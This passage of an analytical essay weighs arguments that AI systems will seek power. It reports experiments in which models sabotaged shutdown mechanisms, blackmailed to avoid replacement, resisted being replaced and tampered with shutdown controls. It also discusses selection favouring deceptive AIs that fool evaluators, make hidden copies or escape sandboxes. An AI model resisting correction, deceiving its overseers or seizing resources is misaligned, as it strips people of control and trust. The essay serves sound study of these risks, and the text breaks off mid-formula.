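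Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random, or that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. For example, if friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

Critics also dispute whether random goals favour survival. *The Veto Variable* cites one critic who gives no better than even odds that the agent he analyses would make choices that promote its survival. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He is right, but such a chance would be far from making conquest inevitable.

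### Goals that expire and goals that defer

A robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee by ten o'clock gains nothing from a plan that takes years, or from avoiding shutdown at five past ten. Turner and colleagues' conjecture that agents will gather resources at the expense of others concerns agents whose discount factor, γ, is close to 1, meaning that they value the distant future almost as much as the present.

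A defender can reply that even a small goal can motivate extreme measures. If the robot cares only about the probability of delivering the cup, it still gains by raising that probability from 99 per cent to 99.9, perhaps by locking the kitchen door. But trying to seize the world's coffee is unlikely to improve on 99 per cent, since the attempt could easily make the robot late. The more serious problem is that a company that wants an AI to run its factories for ten years can't give it a goal that ends after one morning.

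A goal can also lead an AI to defer to people. Russell and his collaborators showed that a machine that wants what its owner wants, but is unsure what that is, can have a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. The expected value of going ahead is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and the value of switching itself off is 0. If it lets her decide, and she stops it whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore prefers to let her control the switch. It loses this reason if it becomes certain of what she wants or concludes that she is a poor judge of it. Engineers would also first have to make it care about what she wants, which is much of the original problem.

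A broader objection is that AIs lack the kind of motives that would lead them to protect themselves and seek power. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that we use the word "goal" for two very different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations, a sense of self and a deep urge to survive. An AI's "goal" is a narrow, context-dependent target, and he writes that an unprompted language model will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". Boudry accepts that natural selection among AIs in the wild could eventually produce real drives, but he sees no reason to expect them to come with intelligence.

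Boudry is right that intelligence doesn't supply motives, but Bostrom agrees, since his orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. The coffee robot doesn't need an urge to survive either. It has a reason to stay on because it can't get the coffee if it is switched off.

An AI does need to keep pursuing something over time, and here Boudry has a better point. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. A reader of Boudry's essay replied that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so, that this period is growing quickly, and that longer-running agents will come soon. If so, Boudry's objection will weaken as companies build agents for longer projects.

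Thorstad is optimistic for a different reason, namely that language models understand instructions much better than the machines in older thought experiments. Russell once imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused because the plan would cause unnecessary harm. Turner had already answered this kind of argument by saying that an AI may understand what we wanted and still not do it. GPT-4o's reply shows that it could give the right answer, but we have to give models tasks and tools and watch them to learn what they will do.

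### Shutdown and blackmail tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models simple maths problems and set up a shutdown mechanism that could stop their work. The models often sabotaged the mechanism. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then argued that the instructions may have conflicted, since a model can't both finish its task and let itself be shut down halfway. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko agree in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) that unclear instructions and the models' sensitivity to wording explain much of the result. A model that resists shutdown to finish its task may have misunderstood its instructions without caring about its survival.

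Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study, also from 2025, put 16 models into fictional companies where they faced threats such as replacement. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal in the scenario, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. It may also have been playing a role or following instructions. Some models justified their actions by their value to the company rather than to themselves.

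Later uses of the blackmail scenario show that the rate of blackmail depends heavily on the details. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, which blackmailed in 65 per cent of runs when the compromising secret was an extramarital affair and 36 per cent when it was bribery. Assigning the model the role of "principal" cut the rate to 11 per cent in the affair version, and combining "principal" with "mother" cut it to 8 per cent in the bribery version. A change of role would probably not prevent most of the blackmail if a settled wish to survive were driving it.

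*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that no model carried out the harmful act in 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. Some of the blackmail runs hit a length limit while the model was still explaining its refusal. These results are only weak evidence that newer models are safe, because the scenarios are public and models may have learned to recognise them. The paper calls for harder and less public tests.

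### Refusing a better replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent answers rather than blackmail. They asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored better on average, using 1,000 generated scenarios. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. A case counted as self-preservation when the model chose to keep the old system in the first role but recommended the upgrade in the second, given the same figures.

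More than half the models did this in over 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4. Ability alone didn't determine the rate: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3 per cent, while its more capable successor, GPT-5.2, had a rate of 61.3 per cent. Most models were more biased when the replacement was only slightly better, which let them invent drawbacks to switching.

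The researchers also added sentences to the instructions for two versions of Qwen3-30B, an openly available model. One version answers directly, and the other reasons at length first.

| What the instructions added | Direct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
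| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests first | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version became less biased when it detected that it was being tested, so its better results may partly come from predicting what the testers wanted.

These models might argue for whichever side the prompt assigns them. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues also had them judge the same cases as outsiders. Models playing the replacement mostly gave the same verdicts as they did as outsiders, but the most biased models often gave different verdicts when playing the system in use. The distortion therefore came mainly from resisting replacement. But defending one's job may be part of playing an incumbent, and Migliarini and colleagues say their measure captures the models' choices, not the motives behind them.

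Another of their tests makes survival a less likely motive. When models answered under their own names, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Either replacement would have ended its job, so it seems to have favoured its own product family. Instrumental convergence doesn't straightforwardly predict resistance here anyway, because a robot that only wants people to have coffee should step aside for one that fetches it better.

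Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault. It accepted nearly any challenger, even some with worse published scores, so its low rate of self-preservation may reflect too much deference rather than good judgement.

Models can also learn from examples to defend themselves. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a model on replies that treated its continued operation as worth preserving, then tested it in 36 new scenarios. In one, it worked at a university help desk during a change of systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it remain available to the university. It did not refuse the work or deceive anyone. A model could learn to argue for its own survival from its training text without working out that survival would serve its goals.

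### Breaking rules to finish the job

The best test of the coffee-robot argument would vary how useful a forbidden action is and keep everything else the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did roughly this. They gave ten models seven ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to submit its analyses before the machine it was running on was due to shut down, and the shortcut was to tamper with the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts involved taking another team's budget or using an account with more computing time. Not all of the shortcuts involved classic convergent goals.

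The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the matched baseline. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Russell's robot would behave this way, since it has a reason to break a rule only when the rule keeps it from getting the coffee. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, similarly attributes the results of the earlier Anthropic and Palisade experiments to AIs pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

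Uuk and colleagues rate the overall evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating describes the quality of the experiments, not how likely the behaviour is. They covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the studies tested only reactions to an immediate threat, not long-term efforts to gain resources. More capable agents may therefore behave differently.

In *Instrumental Choices*, though, two Gemini models took 66.3 per cent of the shortcuts. All ten models had the same tasks and incentives, so a shortcut's usefulness can't by itself explain why most of them usually didn't take it.

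## Whether competition between AIs breeds selfish ones

Some of the models in *Instrumental Choices* broke rules far more readily than others. Companies will build on some of today's models and abandon the rest, so the next generation will resemble the ones they keep. If the models that break rules earn companies more money, later AIs may put themselves before people, without anyone intending it or any AI reasoning that selfishness would serve its goals. This second route to step 2 doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an AI reason to protect itself.

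### What natural selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those differences. None of this requires DNA. As Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*, Darwin had already applied natural selection to languages.

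Suppose a thousand shops run AI sales assistants with slightly different instructions, and every month the shops with poor sales adopt the instructions of the most successful shops, with small changes. All three conditions hold here. If pushy assistants sell more, they will spread, even if no shop owner wanted them.

Language models can meet the conditions more directly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can reproduce itself with heritable variation, although it relies on its surroundings for training and computing power, much as a virus relies on a host cell. But a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving, so an AI that only duplicated its own files could become very numerous without becoming any more selfish.

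### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) makes the best-known case for worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, with little regard for humans.

He illustrates the mechanism with a story he calls speculative. Companies give their AI agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may rarely break the law, but it has all the law-abiding agent's options and a few more, so it does better whenever it can break the law undetected. Competitors then have to adopt similar agents or lose business.

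Human oversight weakens for the same reason. If an AI has produced good advertisements for a year, checking its work looks like a waste of money, so the company stops checking and later gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks expects military competition to push governments the same way. Once AIs have this much freedom, those that persuade their overseers never to switch them off will outlast those that don't.

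Hendrycks adds that this could happen quickly. A human generation takes decades, but an AI could copy and edit its own code in moments, so millions or billions of AI generations might pass in one human lifetime. One careful developer could not prevent the outcome, because less careful developers would build agents that outcompete the safe ones.

He accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and others who return the favour. He doubts that either mechanism would protect us from AIs that surpass us at everything, because they would not be our relatives and we might have little to offer them in return.

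### Selfish traits and selfish motives

A trait is selfish in the evolutionary sense if it spreads its own copies at the expense of others. A virus is selfish in this sense, but it doesn't want anything. A gene that makes a bird feed her chicks can spread because the chicks carry it too, so a "selfish" gene can produce a devoted parent. Step 2, however, requires an AI with selfish motives.

Boudry gives the example of a moth whose wings deceive predators. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving them, but its genes have "interests" in the sense that their future numbers depend on whether the deception works. He argues that a language model's lies don't serve even this kind of interest, because the model's future copying doesn't depend on whether anyone believes them. That seems too strong, because if a company trains its next model on the answers users liked, a model that flatters people successfully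 will influence its successors more than one that tells them unwelcome truths.

Selection can also produce real motives. Hunger and fear helped our ancestors survive in situations that no fixed set of reflexes could have covered. Similarly, an AI lineage that survived many different attempts to delete it might acquire a general desire to exist, or it might acquire only a habit of making backups.

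Even a real motive need not be to benefit the individual AI. A honeybee that dies after stinging a bear protects a hive full of relatives. Thousands of identical copies of an AI may run at once, and a design whose copies shut themselves down whenever that helped the others could spread faster than one whose copies each tried to keep running. Such AIs would not be selfish as individuals, but they might still take everything they could for their own kind.

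### A selfish variant at 1 per cent

Suppose 1 per cent of the AI agents in use have a selfish trait, and each leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than an ordinary agent. The ratio of selfish to ordinary agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.1ⁿ/99. If the trait reduces copying by 10 per cent instead, the ratio is 0.9ⁿ/99.

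| Generation | Selfish share with a 10% advantage | Selfish share with a 10% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.35% |
| 50 | 54% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.00003% |

If selfish agents have the advantage, they outnumber the others by about 139 to 1 after 100 generations. If they have the disadvantage, only about one agent in 3.7 million is selfish by then.

Whether competition favors a selfish trait depends on who controls copying and how much they notice. Suppose some AI agents tend to make hidden copies of themselves. On an unguarded network, the trait spreads because every hidden copy is another agent that has it. In a company that deletes any agent it catches doing this, the trait may die out, even if the agents are identical to those on the network.

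Suppose the company catches and deletes a fraction *c* of the selfish agents each generation, and the rest keep their 10 per cent advantage. The ratio now changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *c*), so the trait declines only if the company catches more than one selfish agent in eleven. If it catches 20 per cent, the factor is 0.88 and the trait disappears. If it catches 5 per cent, the factor is 1.045, and selfish agents make up about 45 per cent of the population after 100 generations.

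New variants complicate this. If one ordinary agent's copy in every thousand turned out selfish, the trait would settle at about 1 per cent despite a 10 per cent disadvantage. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the general rule, known as the Price equation:

Change in a trait's average = Cov(relative fitness, trait) + average change from parent to offspring

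Fitness here means reproductive success. The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Breeders can make the first term negative by refusing to copy selfish agents, but the process described by the second term may keep producing new ones.

The example also assumes that a working selfish variant already exists. Evolving a complicated ability, such as hiding from skilled engineers, could take far longer than 100 generations.

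### AI as a domestic animal

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but consider them a minimal test. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, changes are small, offspring inherit only from their parents, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they spread without mutating.

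AI development differs from the clear cases in most of these respects. Engineers borrow ideas from competing companies, so lines of descent mix. They sometimes replace a whole design at once. Above all, they can partly foresee what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more that intelligent planning directs the process, the less reason we have to expect the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce.

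They think domestication is a better comparison, which an essay for Human Progress defines as human control over an animal's reproduction. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't let them mate. Even ruthless competition between dogs can therefore produce gentle ones. Similarly, if customers and regulators want obedient AI, companies will compete to supply it.

The essay admits that people have bred some dogs, such as pit bulls, for aggression towards other animals. An army might likewise breed AIs that attack its enemies. These could be terrible weapons, but they would not be selfish as long as they did what the army wanted.

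Planning is reassuring only if people do the planning and want something safe. If AIs designed their own successors, the process could be highly directed, and so not very Darwinian, but with little human foresight. Boudry and Friederich allow that self-improving AIs may eventually direct some of the process. They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

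### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans choose what to copy, from ecosystem scenarios, in which whatever spreads by itself persists. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

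One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program that the biologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. Small programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for space and processing time. Ray gave them no task. Parasites soon evolved, shorter programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. The programs had no motives and stayed inside Ray's computer.

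Programs also cheat when people set the goal. adaptivesoftware's *The artificial life lesson* describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving changes to it. When a test checked whether a program's output was in sorted order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file. The researchers controlled reproduction completely, but they selected for passing the test, so they got programs they didn't want.

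Müller and his co-authors also object to the comparison with farm animals. We breed cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait makes them harder to control. We breed AI for cognitive ability, which closes "the very gap that enables human control". Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess computers have been getting stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence brings a desire to escape, but a weaker reason to think we could control an AI that already had this desire, since being good at chess doesn't help a program deceive its owner or copy itself to another machine.

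In July 2026, Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a letter in PNAS. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that even breeding can go wrong, because we will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

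The analogy with dog breeding is less comforting once scale is considered, because a breeder who misjudges a litter releases only a few dogs, while a flawed AI model may be used millions of times a day. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If people then use the model ten million times a day, it will happen about ten times a day.

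### Whether a market counts as breeding

Most of the remaining disagreement is about markets. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already subjects AI to the dangerous kind of natural selection. Müller and his co-authors don't go that far, but they argue that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Müller's group says this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select its model for docility, while a platform using that model selects for holding people's attention and a criminal selects for getting past filters.

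Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties without any central plan, often without realizing it. He thinks decentralized selection makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish, because different people want different things. He accepts that criminals may breed harmful AIs, just as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but he blames such harm on human intentions rather than blind evolution.

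*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why the question is hard to settle. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly different instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of one) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents.

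Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the second. Agents that wrote less saved money but made more mistakes. By the end, some agents had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In a comparison group, where the program replaced agents at random, accuracy did not fall and may have risen slightly, so the fall in the second market came from selection.

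The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and nobody told them about payments or bankruptcy. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interests.

Boudry could reasonably call this bad breeding. The imaginary customers got wrong answers because they paid for them, whereas real customers would abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. But Pilgrim and colleagues note that in some kinds of work nobody can check the answers, or nobody does. A market can also count as breeding and still produce traits that no one chose, just as people who wanted flat-faced dogs ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe.

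Whether harmful behaviour makes an AI less likely to be copied matters more than the label. A dog that bites loses its chance to breed because its owner finds out and cares. A market works similarly when an AI harms its own users in ways they notice. But an AI that secretly breaks the law for its owner mostly harms other people, who have no say in whether the owner buys the next version. Hendrycks's agent with the weaker constraint could therefore spread even if humans made every decision about copying.

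That would be bad, but it would not establish step 2, because the agent would be breaking the law for its owner's benefit rather than its own. A market would produce selfish AIs only if those that pursued their own survival or resources were copied more than the others, and their owners either didn't notice or tolerated it.

Deception might make this possible. Harris models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness need not rise in this model, because programs may design worse and worse successors. But suppose fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. Harris proves that the population then approaches the highest reachable fitness. For example, suppose a program can earn up to 10 units of computing power through honest work and up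 to 3 more by fooling human evaluators. If ability and deception evolve independently, the population ends up with programs that earn nearly all 13.

Boudry replies that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, so deception is selected against. He also cites evidence that models are scoring better on alignment tests. But retraining punishes only the deception that companies detect, and a model that deceived its evaluators well would also score well on their tests. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. This would remove the advantage of fooling people, though programs can cheat on objective tests too, as GenProg did by deleting a file.

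### If AIs went feral

Müller and his co-authors think some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, which are coding problems, and that none of the agents reproduces on its own in the wild. He is right about this example, because the agents that leave descendants are mostly those that do well on tasks people set.

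Müller and colleagues have better evidence in two other studies. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions. In the other, models exploited weaknesses in machines to copy themselves onto them without authorization. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities make an ecosystem possible.

A reader of Boudry's July essay thought OpenAI's agents had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral by escaping from a sandbox and hacking the AI company Hugging Face. The escape shows that companies can lose control of their agents. It isn't evidence of Darwinian evolution, which requires agents to leave copies with inherited differences and some copies to outlast others over many generations.

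Boudry himself thinks someone will probably release self-replicating AIs eventually, by accident or on purpose, and he agrees that they would be hard to eradicate. An imperfect attempt to delete them would leave the ones best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria alive.

Boudry expects a long arms race rather than the end of the world. Computer viruses and the software that detects them have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that humans are an exception, since our ancestors wiped out several species of large animals, but he argues that those animals were not intelligent, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs on our side. His argument depends on the domesticated AIs being loyal and capable enough to win.

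Feral AIs would at least start with the traits we bred into them. Another reader pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people bred to be friendly. This might give us some time, but in the worked example, a rare trait took over within 100 generations.

Both sides want humans to keep control of how AIs reproduce. Müller and his co-authors propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, but he rejects a general appeal to precaution, arguing that excessive caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops has led to deaths. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*,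 add that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

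## Whether sharing a world makes AIs and humans rivals

Even if a careless market made an AI selfish, the AI would still need a reason to come into conflict with people. According to step 3, it will be humans' rival because it shares resources and power with them. But an AI can compete with people for resources without competing for power, or for power without competing for resources.

### Electricity and off switches

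An AI and people become rivals over resources when they want the same energy, land or chips and there is too little for both. More supply eases this rivalry. For example, if a data centre and a city compete for 100 megawatts on a hot evening, opening a second power station reduces the conflict.

Rivalry over control arises because people can switch an AI off, retrain it to want something else, or build a competitor that replaces it. Suppose a selfish AI is on an uninhabited island with a geothermal plant that produces more power than the AI will ever use, and nobody else wants the island or the power. The AI still has a reason to want people to be unable to shut the plant down, and people have a reason to keep that ability in case the AI turns out to be dangerous. Extra electricity doesn't resolve this conflict, because anything that protects the AI from people also makes it harder for them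 to stop it.

An AI and humans could be rivals for control even if resources weren't scarce, but only if the AI expected that people might use their control against it. Airline passengers don't fight the pilot for the controls, although the pilot could kill them all, because they expect to land safely. A selfish AI might tolerate an off switch for a similar reason, particularly if a court had to approve its use, but only while the AI trusted the court.

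### Hobbes on why people quarrel

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three reasons people fight when no common power keeps them in check. Competition makes them attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") for safety, and glory for reputation.

Competition between an AI and people arises whenever both want the same resources. Fear arises more easily, because it requires only that each side can hurt the other. Hobbes thought that even people who would be content with a modest life may have to attack first, since those who only defend themselves eventually lose to neighbours who keep expanding. The AI on the island and people could reason this way about each other.

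Hobbes, however, was writing about people of roughly equal power. He thought the weakest man could kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others. An AI that its owners could easily delete has good reason to fear them but can do little about it. One too powerful for humans to threaten has little to fear, except that people might build another as strong. Fear is therefore most dangerous somewhere between these extremes, when either side could still lose.

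Of Hobbes's causes of conflict, glory applies least to a selfish AI. Hobbes observed that men will fight over a word or a smile if they take it as a sign of contempt, but a selfish AI gains nothing from admiration itself. It might still want a reputation for retaliating, because one harsh reprisal can make a thousand other people more careful. It might also have picked up something like pride from the human writing in its training data, but selfishness alone wouldn't produce that.

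### Parts and meals

Rivals can still be useful to each other. Suppose that an AI can make 100 machine parts or 50 meals an hour, and that it needs meals for the engineers who maintain it. A human can make 1 part or 2 meals an hour. The AI is faster at both jobs, but it gives up two parts for each meal it makes, while a human gives up only half a part.

If they trade at one part per meal, the AI gets its meal for one part instead of two. A human who cooks for an hour and sells one of the two meals ends up with a meal and a part, instead of the meal and half a part they would have made alone. Any price between half a part and two parts per meal would leave both better off.

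Economists call this comparative advantage, an idea usually credited to David Ricardo. The economist Noah Smith has used it to argue that people could keep good jobs alongside very capable AIs, because using computing power for work people can do would take it away from more valuable uses. Computing power is scarce at present. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. The world has more than three billion workers. But Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, so an argument that depends on AI's time being expensive may not hold for long.

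### When taking beats trading

The example left out the land and energy the human needs to live. Suppose that the land and energy supporting the human for each hour of work could instead run the AI's machines for an extra six minutes, long enough to make ten parts. The human's two meals save the AI four parts, and it gives the human two of those in exchange, so it gains two parts an hour from trade. Forced labour would gain it at most four, still fewer than the ten it could make by using the human's land and energy itself.

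The AI therefore does better by taking whenever

value of the inputs in the AI's hands − cost of taking them > gain from trade

Here the AI gains more by taking than by trading if 10 minus the parts it would lose by taking exceeds 2, so it keeps trading only if taking would lose it at least eight parts an hour. We can't use the theory of comparative advantage to work out whether it would lose that much, because the theory assumes that both parties exist and keep what they own. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* also concludes that people who already have some protection against seizure can expect the AI to trade with them, but that the prospect of trade doesn't protect them further.

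As *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out, he accepts that his argument could fail if people and AIs compete for a scarce resource such as energy. Horses, for example, always had some job at which they were least bad compared with lorries, but their work often no longer paid for their hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that the world's horse population has fallen by 40 per cent since 1890, and Europe's by 90 per cent.

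### Barnett and Yudkowsky on trade with a superintelligence

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses AIs far more capable than people. He accepts comparative advantage, and gives an example in which two countries trade hot dogs for buns, saving one country an hour of labour and the other five. But he rejects the inference that trading with people must be worth more than taking what they have. When Europeans reached the Americas, trading with the inhabitants did not turn out to be worth more to them than taking the land.

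His main example is sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't give you $77 merely because he can afford to. You could sell him a biscuit for $77 only if he couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere.

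A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. The rich sometimes spare a little, and an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare enough. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault has to want to give the money, which is a good answer if the AI is wholly selfish.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that hopes to see AI automate all human work, expects self-interested AIs to trade with us. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, he objected that an AI could have alternatives to trade without choosing them. Another reader suggested that, with advanced nanotechnology, taking people apart would take fewer resources than trading with them. Barnett asked why, and whether the calculation accounted for people fighting back. He argues more broadly that parties usually lose more by going to war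 than by compromising, even when one is much stronger. Countries with almost no army mostly live in peace beside much stronger ones, and a paperclip maximiser with a job could spend its wages on paperclips without risking a war.

Yudkowsky and Barnett mostly address different parts of the inequality above. Yudkowsky compares what our land and sunlight are worth to an AI with what it could gain by trading, while Barnett considers what the AI would have to give up to take them. Both could be right, but Barnett's reply, if it succeeds, is an objection to step 4 and does not refute step 3.

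An AI that betrayed humanity might lose the trust of other AIs that found out. Another reader made a similar point by asking whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to hear about it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people who see a farmer take his hen's eggs don't conclude that he is a thief. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours. But the comparison works best if all the AIs are sure which of them count as farmers, because a weaker AI that watched a stronger one dispossess humans might wonder whether it would be next.

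### A ruler who taxes

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, defends a more modest optimism. He imagines an AI that wants zinc for paperclips, doesn't care about human welfare, and is too strong for any government to punish. This AI still has a reason to leave people some of the zinc they mine, because if it took everything, they would have little reason to mine more.

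If the AI steals everything, it gets S in the first year and a smaller amount, s, in every later year. If it takes only a tax, it gets T every year, where T is less than S but more than s. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. It prefers taxing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI taxes people when its patience, δ, is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a digital AI to be at least that patient because it has no natural lifespan.

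But the result depends on s being smaller than T. If the AI could run the mines without people and earn 60 a year, s would be 60 and the condition would become 40δ ≥ 60, which no δ below 1 can satisfy. Patience would then make things worse, because a patient AI cares more about having the mines for ever. Thompson anticipates this objection and argues that a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power than mining zinc. It might then leave the mining to humans while its time is scarce, but not if it valued their land and energy more than their zinc.

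Thompson considers two other ways people might restrain such an AI. They might move their work to a rival superintelligence that took less, or produce only enough to live on until the AI agreed to pay for zinc in advance. He assumes that an impatient AI would ignore people who produced so little, but this assumption fails if the AI wants their land. And even if taxing people is the AI's best policy, it has conquered them if it taxes them forever against their will.

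### What human work would be worth

Economists' wage forecasts bear on whether an AI would gain more by taking from humans than by trading with them. In a competitive market, a worker's wage is roughly what one more worker adds to output, and the price of food and shelter reflects what land and energy could earn in other uses. If wages fall below the cost of staying alive, a person's work is worth less than the land and energy needed to sustain them.

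Barnett himself thinks this will probably happen. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he considers AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He agrees with Yudkowsky that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living. He models output as

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

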